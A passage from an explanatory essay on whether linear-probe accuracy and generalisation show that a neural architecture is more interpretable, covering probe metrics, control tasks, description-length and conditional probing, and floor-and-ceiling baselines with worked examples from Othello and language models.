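# Probe accuracy and generalisation as evidence that an architecture makes representations more interpretable

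## Linear probes and what their accuracy is taken to show

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained on a neural network's internal activations to measure how well they predict some property of the input, such as the part of speech of a word, the position of an object in an image or the truth of a statement. Interpretability researchers have used probes for about a decade, and network designers have begun to cite them too. Suppose two networks are trained on the same images, one with a standard architecture A and the other with a new architecture B. A probe that predicts whether an object is in the left or right half of the image is correct on 84% of test images using A's activations and 93% using B's. The designers conclude that B's representations are cleaner and that B is therefore more interpretable, meaning people can more easily understand what it computes.

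The same question arises in published work on language models. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tests whether mixture-of-experts models are "inherently more interpretable" than ordinary (dense) ones. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many sub-networks. The paper compares the two kinds of model by the scores of probes that may use only a few units of the network. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) makes such a claim in its title, and compares its design with two standard ones on records of chess games.

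### How to fit and score a linear probe

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using learned weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on a new list. The list that layer $\ell$ computes for an input $x$ is a vector $h_\ell(x)$, called the representation of $x$ at that layer. It has $d$ entries, often several hundred or several thousand. The entries are called activations, and each position is called a unit. A transformer, the architecture of most current language models, has one such vector for every token, and successive blocks add their outputs to a running sum called the residual stream.

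To build a linear probe, a researcher freezes the network so that its weights no longer change, runs labelled inputs through it, and records the vector $h_i$ at a chosen layer for each input $i$. Some of these recordings stay aside for testing. On the others the researcher fits a linear model. For a yes-or-no property, with labels $y_i$ equal to 1 or 0, the usual choice is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability:

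$$\hat p_i = \sigma(w^\top h_i + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The fit finds the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log \hat p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat p_i)\Big] + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

For a quantity $z_i$, such as an object's horizontal position, ridge regression minimises the squared error in its place:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(z_i - w^\top h_i - b\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

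In both formulas, the term with $\lambda$ penalises large weights. With thousands of activations and only a few thousand examples, a probe without the penalty can fit chance patterns in the training examples. If the rows of $H$ are the activations and both $H$ and $z$ have mean zero, ridge regression has the exact solution $w = (H^\top H + n\lambda I)^{-1}H^\top z$.

Three scores are common, all computed on the held-out recordings. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, and it can mislead when one answer is frequent: if 90% of the statements in a test are true, a probe that always outputs "true" reaches 90%. The AUROC avoids this. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which looks for traces of errors in language models' activations, gives it as the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Since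 only the ranking counts, a probe can have a high AUROC and a poor accuracy if its threshold sits in the wrong place, which often happens when the data change. For quantities the score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (z_i-\hat z_i)^2}{\sum_i (z_i-\bar z)^2},$$

which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for a probe that does no better than always predicting the mean $\bar z$ of the test data, and negative for one that does worse.

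*Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several settings that affect probe scores, including the penalty, the optimiser, when training stops, the treatment of unequal classes, and the split between training and test data. Scores also depend on where the probe is applied. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports that choosing the best combination of layer and module (the part of a transformer block whose output the probe reads) gave substantially larger gains than choosing the best layer of the residual stream, and that the best fixed choice differed between image models and language models. A comparison of A and B at one conventional location can therefore reflect where each network encodes the information. Searching all locations and keeping the best score introduces a different bias, because a network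 with more locations to probe has more chances of a high score.

### What Alain and Bengio wanted to measure

Linear probing in its present form goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, although other researchers had trained classifiers on word embeddings the year before, according to Belinkov (2021), *Probing Classifiers*. Alain and Bengio worked with image classifiers and started from the puzzle that a simple classifier can read the answer from a network's last layer more easily than from the pixels, even though the last layer contains no more information. By the data processing inequality, if $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then the mutual information obeys $I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y)$, so information about the input can only stay the same or shrink as it passes through the network. They illustrate the puzzle with a photograph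 of a lion beside a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump contains at least as much information as the photograph, but a person could recognise the lion in time to escape only from the photograph.

They therefore wanted to measure the form of the information, meaning how suitable each layer's activations are for a linear classifier. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with a thousand classes, the probe's error was 99% on the raw input, 94% after the first block, 77% about halfway through and 31% after the last block. They also built a 128-layer network with a connection that skipped the first half. The network learned its task, but the probes showed that the skipped half remained unused.

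These comparisons were between layers of a single network, and the probes predicted the labels on which the network had been trained. Alain and Bengio noted that a probe could equally well be trained to predict any other factor, which is how interpretability researchers now use the method. Comparing architectures of different widths raises a problem that Alain and Bengio had already met in 2016 when comparing layers. The layers of Inception v3 ranged from about 4,000 activations to 426,320, so they kept a random 1,000 at each point and conceded that no simple choice was fair to all layers.

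### The linear representation hypothesis

A high score on a linear probe would be a curiosity if networks stored information in arbitrary ways. The reason many researchers give it more weight is the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, made popular: networks represent features of the input as directions in the space of activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the strong version as

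$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i ,$$

where each $\phi_i$ is a fixed direction for one concept and $\alpha_i(x)$ is the strength of that concept in the input. The weak version holds only that some concepts work this way. A famous early example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near the vector for "queen".

Elhage and colleagues give three reasons to expect such directions. A unit that matches its input against a template naturally produces a linear feature. The next layer can pick out a linear feature in one step but would need several for a nonlinear one. Finally, separate directions may let a network apply what it has learned about a feature to inputs very different from those it learned from. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) derives the pattern from the transformer's architecture, arguing that because its parts exchange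 information through linear maps, whatever a later part reads out must lie in a linear subspace. If that is right, an architecture whose parts communicate differently could do worse on linear probes even if its representations were just as orderly.

The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. A linear probe's accuracy would not necessarily reveal this arrangement. Seven points on a circle are the corners of a convex polygon, and a straight line can separate any one corner from the others. A linear classifier can therefore identify all seven days perfectly even though no day has an independent direction.

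Lee and colleagues also argue that the hypothesis is testable only when it specifies a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. The feature then counts as linearly represented if some linear map of the activations predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance. Their best illustration is a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy at predicting whether a square held a black or a white piece, but 99% at predicting whether the piece belonged to the player about to move. The network had organised the board by owner, and the colour that corresponds to each owner changes every turn. When two architectures are compared, a low score for one may therefore mean only that the researchers described the factor in terms that happen to suit the other.

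A small neural network could find more than a linear probe, but linear probes are used partly for a practical reason. Their fit is convex, as Alain and Bengio pointed out, so it has no false minima. The more important reason is that a flexible probe may compute the property itself. With enough capacity, it could work out where an object is from the raw pixels, and its accuracy would then reflect the probe's own computation rather than the representation. Davies and Khakzar (2024) argue the opposing case in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. Networks are nonlinear, and only the last layer has to make anything linearly separable, so a linear probe can miss structure that the middle layers hold and use.

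The choice between linear and nonlinear probes sometimes doesn't affect which of two networks ranks higher. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes raised the scores of both LLaMA2-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B and left Qwen ahead. Belinkov found similar reports in earlier work, but warned that the ranking can reverse when researchers subtract a probe's accuracy on random labels to control for memorisation.

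### What "cleaner" can mean

Belinkov observed that researchers describe good probe scores with words such as "quality", "readability" and "usability", often without defining them. "Cleaner" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to at least five properties of a representation, and a linear probe measures one of them.

The weakest property is that a factor is decodable at all, meaning that some function, however complicated, recovers it from the activations. The data processing inequality implies that no layer can contain more information about the factor than the raw input, so this cannot be what a designer means by an improvement. A linear probe tests linear decodability, which *The Knowing-Saying Gap* treats as the standard way to make precise the claim that a model has encoded a feature. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-III* (2026) likewise interprets a rise in probe accuracy as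 a rise in linear separability, which is a sound but limited conclusion.

A designer may also mean that a factor sits in one unit or a few, so that a person can look at a unit and name what it responds to. A linear probe cannot detect this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the simplest case, two features in two units, rotated by 45°:

$$(z_1, z_2) \;\mapsto\; \left(\frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2},\; \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}\right).$$

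Each unit now responds to both features, but no information is lost. A probe recovers $z_1$ by adding the two units and dividing by $\sqrt 2$. A rotation doesn't change the length of $w$, so the penalty in the formulas above is unchanged and the probe's score is identical before and after. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports a real case. A linear probe over all 256 dimensions of the model's representation predicted errors in the reconstructed angle with an AUROC of 0.925. But when the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, an added network that rewrites activations as a wide code with few active entries, no single entry passed their tests for the same property. In some parts of a model, alignment between features and units is not even meaningful. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could transform the residual stream by any invertible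 matrix and undo the change in the following weights, leaving the same model with entirely different units. There is a reason for features to line up with units only where an architecture treats units separately, for instance by applying a nonlinear function to each.

A probe can read a factor accurately even when that factor accounts for little of the variance of the activations. If position changes the activations only slightly, along a direction in which little else varies, the probe gives that direction a large weight and reads position accurately, while nearly all of the variation between inputs remains unexplained. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) reserves the term "linear world model" for a network in which the factors account for most of the variance.

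The fifth property is whether the model uses the information a probe finds. Later layers may not use it, and Barez and colleagues give the example of information left over from earlier processing. Lee and colleagues treat forming a representation and using it as separate claims, and only an experiment that changes the activations and measures the effect on the output can establish the second.

None of the five ensures that a person can understand the computation. Davies and Khakzar separate the study of what a network represents from the study of the operations it performs on those representations, and a probe contributes to the first. Someone can know that a layer of the Othello network encodes the board by owner without knowing how the network gets from the board to its next move. Anthropic's work on *softmax linear units* measured human understanding more directly. After the researchers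 replaced a transformer's activation function, randomised and blinded experiments showed a significant rise in the share of units that seemed, on quick inspection, to match a concept a person could name. They also found signs that the change had made some features easier to see by hiding others, which a count of readable units would not detect.

### Probes that generalise and models that generalise

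Designers often add that B's advantage holds on unfamiliar data, which can refer to two different experiments. In one, the network and the probe stay fixed while the data change. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trains a probe for truth on one task and measures its AUROC on another. Kutluozen and colleagues train probes on scenes in one visual style and test them on scenes with the same layout in a second style. If the probe still works, its direction means the same thing in both conditions. This is close to what Elhage and colleagues call decomposability, the property that a feature's meaning does not depend on the values of other features. They consider this property the most important of all. A failure is harder to interpret, because the network may encode the factor differently in the new setting, or the probe may have learned something that only correlated with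 the factor in its training data.

The other experiment tests the network's own performance, often with a compositional split. For example, the network is trained on red squares and blue circles, then tested on red circles. Success suggests that the network has separated colour from shape, but other internal structures can produce the same behaviour. A network can also fail the test even though its middle layers separate the factors well, because its final layers, fitted to the training combinations, make poor use of that separation.

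The experiments are easy to confuse in work on image encoders, which often have no task of their own. Researchers fit a linear readout to the frozen features and report its performance as the encoder's, so the same measurement can appear as model performance in one paper and as a probe score in another. "Unfamiliar" is also ambiguous, because cartoon images may be new to a probe trained on photographs but familiar to a network that saw millions of cartoons during training.

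### From a probe score to "more interpretable"

Barez and colleagues include comparing layers in their list of appropriate uses of probing, and claiming to understand the mechanism from probes alone in their list of inappropriate uses. Comparing architectures is on neither list. B's higher score would count as evidence that B is more interpretable only if the following conditions held.

1. The score exceeds what a probe could reach from simple properties of the input or from an untrained copy of the same network.
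2. The factor has the kind of prominence that the designers claim for it, whether that is a large share of the variance or a place in a few readable units.
3. The probe keeps working when the data change in ways that break accidental correlations.
4. B's later layers use the factor in producing the output.
5. The architecture is the cause. A and B had comparable size and training, the researchers searched both equally hard for the best place to probe, and the chosen factors do not favour the way B happens to divide up the world.
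6. People who study B do better at something for which they wanted an interpretable network, such as predicting its mistakes or tracing one to its source.

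## Baselines for a probe score

B's 93% means little until we know what a probe could have scored without B's activations. For example, *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* gave language models written descriptions of a viewer turning left or right by multiples of 90°, and probed the activations at the end of each turn. Probes identified the direction and angle of the turn with more than 99% accuracy in most layers, which is unsurprising because the text states both. They did much worse, at every layer, on the direction the viewer was facing after the turns. A model has to work that direction out, so the lower score is better evidence about what the models compute.

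### Control tasks and selectivity

To measure how much of a score comes from the probe's own learning, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, invented the control task. They worked with ELMo, a language model built from recurrent layers, and trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word occurred, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition. Nothing about English predicts these tags. A probe can only succeed by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

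$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the second could have learned almost any assignment of tags to words. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points. Even the linear probe memorised a great deal, so choosing a linear probe doesn't remove the problem. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compared them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

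They then compared three representations, using the same linear probe:

| Representation | Accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent layers on top of ELMo's word embeddings | 96.3% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first recurrent layer | 97.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second recurrent layer | 96.6% | 31.4 |

The first layer has higher accuracy than the second, which barely beats an untrained network, but the second has clearly higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer, and that probes use it as a shortcut to the part of speech. If the two layers were two architectures, which one looked more interpretable would depend on which score the designers reported. Selectivity doesn't settle the question either, because a network can raise it just by making words harder to recognise, which need not improve its representation of grammar.

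A control task also has to test for the shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will succeed in a patching experiment, which inserts them into a model's computation. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore trains control probes on real labels shuffled among activations at the same position. Assigning each word a random label would not have addressed this shortcut. The real probes beat the controls in all 50 cases at the main layers, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

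Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to judging probes by their selectivity. A lookup table with no learned parameters solves the control task almost perfectly by returning the tag each word had in training and the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore favours those that memorise badly, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. It scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels must come from the probe alone. This doubt is fair for words, because the probe needs the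 representation to identify each word.

### The effort behind a score

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of training data. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count this effort by treating probing as data compression. Alice and Bob both have the activations $x_1,\dots,x_n$, but only Alice has the labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, each of which takes one of $K$ values. She wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a first block of $m$ labels without compression, at $\log_2 K$ bits each. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. The total is the online codelength:

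$$L = m\log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{J}\,\sum_{i\in B_j}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_i\mid x_i)},$$

where $B_j$ is the $j$-th of $J$ blocks and $q_{j-1}(y_i\mid x_i)$ is the probability that the probe, trained on all the earlier blocks, gives to the correct label. A label to which the probe gives a probability of 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, and one to which it gives 0.5 costs a full bit. A representation from which the probe learns quickly therefore produces a short code. Voita and Titov also tried a second code that charges directly for the information in the probe's weights, and the two largely agreed.

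Codelength distinguished real part-of-speech tags from random ones more reliably than accuracy did. On ELMo's input embeddings, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, so the random task looked better encoded. The code was shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302. Across ten probe settings, accuracy put the two tasks in the wrong order eight times and codelength never did. Accuracy also failed to rank ELMo's two recurrent layers reliably. With one random seed for the probe, the first layer scored 97.48% and the second 97.31%, while with another seed the first scored 97.38% and the second 97.48%. Designers who report a gap of a few tenths of a point between two architectures should show that it persists when the seed changes.

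The same approach also distinguishes trained from random weights more clearly than accuracy does. When Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above the embeddings with random ones, part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the code length grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. Most of the accuracy came from the word embeddings and from mixing neighbouring embeddings, which untrained layers also do.

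Codelength also has a weakness, which is that it depends on the size of the dataset. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, prove this with a simple case. Each input is a string of $d$ bits, and its label records whether a fixed but unknown subset of those bits contains an odd number of ones. One representation is a single bit, equal to the label except for occasional random errors. The other is the raw string. With few examples the noisy bit is far better, because a probe can copy it. Once the examples include $d$ linearly independent strings, a probe can solve for the subset exactly and predict perfectly from the raw string, while predictions from the noisy bit are still limited by its errors. Both accuracy and codelength therefore rank the noisy bit higher on small datasets and the raw string higher on large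 ones. Whitney and colleagues recommend fixing a target error and reporting how many examples a probe needs to reach it. This matters when comparing architectures of different widths, because a probe on a wider representation has more weights to fit and may need more examples before its score levels off.

### The data-processing objection

A more basic objection is that no representation can win such a comparison. As explained earlier, processing an input cannot add information about it. Pimentel and colleagues apply this to BERT, a transformer language model. If different sentences always produce different activations, as they almost certainly do, one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from BERT's activations. Writing $S$ for the sentence and $T$ for a grammatical property of it,

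$$I(T; \mathrm{BERT}(S)) = I(T; S).$$

The activations then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. On this view, a researcher should always use the most accurate probe, because it gives the tightest estimate of that information, and a perfect probe would reveal facts only about the language, not about BERT. Likewise, if A and B both preserve the input, they would contain equal information about every factor.

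Pimentel and colleagues also measured how much information BERT's activations added to fastText, a set of word embeddings that ignore context. They estimated that BERT gave more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, the largest gain was 12%, in English. In theory, the differences cannot be negative, but several of the part-of-speech differences were, because real probes learn from limited data and BERT's activations were sometimes harder to learn from than the simpler embeddings. So the experiment measured how easily a probe could extract the information. They acknowledge this interpretation and recommend that future work study ease of extraction, which they consider hard to define.

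Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, take up that suggestion. Like Alain and Bengio with their hexadecimal dump, they hold that information can be present but hard to use. They draw on a measure called $\mathcal V$-information, which restricts the predictor to a chosen family of functions $\mathcal V$, such as linear classifiers. The uncertainty about a property $Y$ that remains after observing a representation $R$ is

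$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\; \mathbb E\big[-\log f[R](Y)\big],$$

and the usable information is the reduction from $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ to $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R)$. If $\mathcal V$ contains every function, this is ordinary mutual information, and the data-processing objection applies in full. If $\mathcal V$ contains only linear classifiers, processing can increase the usable information, and a linear probe estimates it. The objection therefore fails against linear probing, but it does limit what designers can claim. B's higher score shows that its representation is easier for a linear reader to use. The designers need a reason, independent of the scores, for caring about that kind of reader.

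### Conditional probing

The simplest baseline is a second probe on something cheap, such as the word embeddings, whose score the researcher subtracts. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this can be unfair. Imagine a representation that encodes the part of speech only where the word alone leaves it ambiguous, as with "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Such cases are rare, so a probe on this representation would do worse than one on the embeddings, and the subtraction would give a negative number. Yet the representation contains exactly what the embeddings lack. Conditional probing gives the baseline $E$ to both probes:

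$$\mathrm{Perf}\big([E;\,\phi(X)]\big) - \mathrm{Perf}\big([E;\,\mathbf 0]\big).$$

The first probe receives the baseline together with the representation $\phi(X)$, and the second receives the baseline padded with zeros. Comparing them measures what the representation adds to the baseline, without penalising it for information it leaves out.

Conditional probing partly resolved the puzzle about ELMo's layers. With plain subtraction, the first layer had 0.20 bits of usable information about parts of speech and the second had 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the first layer's advantage came from information already in the embeddings. In RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, the part-of-speech information that the embeddings lacked persisted into deeper layers than plain subtraction had suggested. Conditional probing changed nothing for named entities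 and sentiment.

Some recent studies compute their baselines from the input text, without using the network. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes language models for information about a text's authorship, compares its probes with classifiers that receive short sequences of characters or words, and with one that receives 14 surface statistics such as text length and punctuation. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which probes for unsafe prompts, fits the same kind of classifier to activations and to word counts. Another of its baselines uses only the number of characters in the prompt. Such baselines are useful for comparing architectures because they are the same for every network that reads the same text.

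### Floors, ceilings and headroom

A baseline establishes how low a meaningless score can be. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds an upper reference point, since some factors are impossible to predict perfectly from the available data. Let $T$ be the factor, $I$ the full input and $O$ a restricted part or description of the input that the researcher declares in advance. The floor and the ceiling are the best $R^2$ that any predictor could achieve from each:

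$$\rho_O^2 = 1-\frac{\mathbb E[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1-\frac{\mathbb E[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

The gap between them is the headroom. If a probe on the representation scores $R_H^2$, the share of the headroom it recovers is

$$U = \frac{R_H^2-\rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2-\rho_O^2}.$$

$U$ is 0 when the probe only matches the floor, 1 when it reaches the ceiling and negative when it falls below the floor.

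Garg tested the measure on simulated meta-analysis, a task for which the floor and ceiling can be computed exactly. A meta-analysis combines several studies of one effect. Here, each of 32 simulated studies has an estimate $x_i$ and a reported sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$, which measures the noise from its limited sample. The true effects also vary between studies, with an unreported variance $\tau^2$. The correct weight for a study is $1/(\sigma_i^2+\tau^2)$, so a network must infer $\tau^2$ from the spread of the estimates to combine the studies well. Garg trained small transformers to predict the overall effect, then probed them for the logarithm of the total weight. The floor uses only the sampling variances, and the ceiling also uses the estimates.

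The test data then shifted so that sampling noise became the larger source of uncertainty. For the largest transformer the results were:

| Data | Floor | Ceiling | Probe $R^2$ | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Shifted | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

The raw scores worsened because the ceiling fell by almost half, not because the representation deteriorated. Noisier studies contain less information about $\tau^2$, and the probe recovered about the same share of what remained. The small rise in $U$ is within the variation between training runs. Conditional probing alone would have been misleading. With linear probes, the gain over the sampling variances fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom fell in proportion, from 0.62 to 0.33.

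Although $U$ stayed stable under the shift, prediction error rose 12 to 15 times in all the networks but the smallest. Their error was within 3% of that of an ideal estimator that knows $\tau^2$ on the original data, but 2.1 to 2.6 times that estimator's error on the shifted data. Some of that increase is unavoidable because the networks are not given $\tau^2$, but Garg did not compute the best error achievable without it. The stable $U$ therefore does not show whether the networks used the information they had less well after the shift.

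The headroom between floor and ceiling can disappear in two ways. The floor rises if the factor stops depending on the hidden variable, which would happen in the meta-analysis if sampling noise were so large that $\tau^2$ hardly affected the weights. The ceiling falls if the hidden variable can no longer be inferred from the data, and this accounted for most of the lost headroom in the experiment.

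The same network can also get very different raw scores on different datasets. Garg probed scGPT, a model trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends on how much a gene's activity truly varies between cells. The floor was the score reached using only sequencing depth, which is how thoroughly each cell had been sequenced. On one dataset, the probe scored 0.81, with a floor of 0.60 and a ceiling of 0.97, so it recovered 57% of the headroom. On another, it scored 0.57, with a floor of 0.13 and the same ceiling, so it recovered 52%. The raw scores differed by 0.24, but the shares of headroom recovered differed by only five percentage points.

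### Published probes re-examined

Garg also computed floors for four well-known claims about what language models and an Othello network represent, using simple descriptions of the input, such as sequences of two to four characters in a place name. The ceiling for Othello is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. Garg set the ceiling to 1 for the other claims because it could not be estimated. The table gives a selection, with $R^2$ for places and accuracy for the rest. Paired scores are for the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of the language model Llama-2.

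| Factor | Floor | Probe score | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 70% / 77% |
| Location of places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 63% / 75% |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −17% / 4% |
| Othello square: black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Othello square: mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
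| Truth, from number comparisons to translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
| A user's age group | 0.98 | 0.98 | 11% |
| A user's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 27% |

The claim that Llama-2 represents geography holds up for the world and the United States. Spelling accounts for much of the raw probe score, but the probes recover most of what spelling leaves unexplained. The claim does not hold up for New York City. Place names there often include a borough or a number, and a classifier given only the spelling does about as well as probes on the larger model's activations and better than probes on the smaller model's.

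In Othello, placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs to the player's colour. The richest floor knows which player placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but never works out the flips. It predicts 80% of squares correctly. The linear probe for black and white scores 74%, so

$$U = \frac{0.74-0.80}{1-0.80} = -0.30 .$$

The probe's accuracy is thus no evidence that the network tracks the flips. When the labels are relative to the player about to move, which is the form in which the network was found to organise its board, a linear probe recovers 92% of the headroom. That score does require the effect of the flips. (Interventions on Othello networks test whether the board affects the moves, which no floor can establish.)

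For truth, the outcome depends on the test data. Wording alone predicts little within most datasets of true and false statements, but it reaches 97–99% accuracy on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, so high probe accuracy within those datasets is worthless as evidence. The transfer result in the table is much stronger evidence, because a text classifier trained on the number comparisons is at chance on Spanish–English translations, while the probes still reach 97%. Wording can also signal truth in one dataset and falsehood in another. A text classifier trained on "larger than" statements gets every "smaller than" statement wrong, and the probes score 7% in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in the 70-billion-parameter one. Garg does not calculate $U$ there, since a floor far below chance is no longer a sensible zero point.

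The weakest case is the claim that a chatbot's activations reveal an internal model of its user. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, the chatbot under study, wrote the conversations in the dataset by playing users of a given age, gender, education or social status. Plain word and character counts predict these attributes with 92–98% accuracy, about as well as the probes. The chatbot may still represent its user, but this dataset cannot show that it does.

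### How far the result depends on the floor

The Othello figure of −30% depends on what information the floor uses and how the floor is computed. A floor that uses only the move number and the square's position reaches 62%, and the same probe recovers 33% of the headroom. If the floor also uses the last four moves, the probe recovers 24%. The figure becomes negative only when the floor includes the complete record of disc placement. The best floor also came from a nonlinear method, while the probe was linear. With a linear method for both, the floor drops to 76% and $U$ is −7%. Conditional probing gives a gain of −0.1 percentage points. All the comparisons with disc placement support the conclusion that the linear probe adds nothing to it, but the size of the shortfall comes mostly from the mismatch between methods.

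Such dependence is not universal. Garg probed a model fine-tuned on chemical data for the energies of molecular orbitals, and enriched the floor in four steps from a list of atoms to a detailed physical description. The share of headroom recovered fell only from 71% to 69% for one energy and from 86% to 82% for the other. The recommendation to declare the floor before looking at the probe scores, and to report a series of floors when no single one is obvious, seems right because designers could otherwise choose a weak floor after the fact.

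An underestimated ceiling inflates $U$, and so does an underestimated floor. In the language-model cases, a ceiling of 1 pushes $U$ down, but a better text classifier might raise the floor, so the published values probably contain errors in both directions. $U$ also becomes unstable when the headroom is tiny. For the user's education, the probe is at 96% and the floor at 97%, and this one-point difference gives a $U$ of −24%.

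The floors for language models also have a different meaning from those in the meta-analysis. The sampling variances in the meta-analysis lack information that the full input contains, whereas the character sequences in a place name contain, in principle, about as much information as the name itself. The floor is what a particular classifier can learn from these sequences with the probe's training data, and more data could raise it. In these cases, $U$ therefore measures ease of extraction, and the choice of classifier matters as much as it does for a probe.

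$U$ can be unfair in the way Hewitt and colleagues described, because a representation that discards what is in $O$ and keeps only what is new may score below the floor. Garg defines a variant that removes this penalty by giving the probe both $O$ and the activations. With ideal predictors, this variant is never lower than $U$. In the meta-analysis and Othello experiments, both measures led to the same conclusions.

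### What a shared floor does to a comparison of architectures

Suppose that A and B receive the same inputs and that the researchers test both on the same examples, with one floor and one ceiling. The floor then cancels out of the difference:

$$U_B - U_A = \frac{R_B^2 - R_A^2}{\rho_I^2-\rho_O^2}.$$

Normalisation cannot reverse the order of the scores, but it can greatly change the apparent size of the difference. In the example of objects in the left or right half of an image, A scored 84% and B 93%, and the ceiling is 100%. If the floor is 50%, A recovers 68% of the headroom and B 86%. If the average brightness of each half already predicts the answer 82% of the time, A recovers 11% and B 61%, so A's probe barely beats brightness alone. If brightness predicts it 95% of the time, both scores are below the floor, and the nine-point gap is no evidence that either network computes position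 from anything subtler than brightness.

The order can change when the two networks have different reference points. The scores may come from different datasets, as with scGPT, or B may receive sharper images and so have a higher ceiling. The order can also change when each network has its own baseline. Selectivity uses a separate control score for each representation, which is how ELMo's second layer overtook its first. Using an untrained copy of each architecture as the baseline can also change the order. Suppose training raises probe accuracy from 60% to 84% on A and from 85% to 93% on B. B still scores higher, but training closes 60% of the gap to 100% in A and only 53% in B.

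The right baseline depends on the purpose. A floor computed from the input tests whether a score reflects more than obvious cues. It is the same for both networks, so it leaves B ahead. The untrained copies are used to distinguish what an architecture passes along before training from what training adds. In the last example, B's designers could fairly say that their architecture makes position easier to read, but most of that advantage was there before training.

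## Factors that can be read out but fill little of the representation

In the last example, a probe on B's untrained copy reached 85% accuracy. Theory predicts that this can happen, because a wide layer of random nonlinear units computes so many different functions of the input that a linear probe can closely approximate almost any smooth factor with a weighted sum of them. So a factor that a probe reads perfectly may account for only a small part of the variation in the activations.

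### Why untrained networks allow accurate probes

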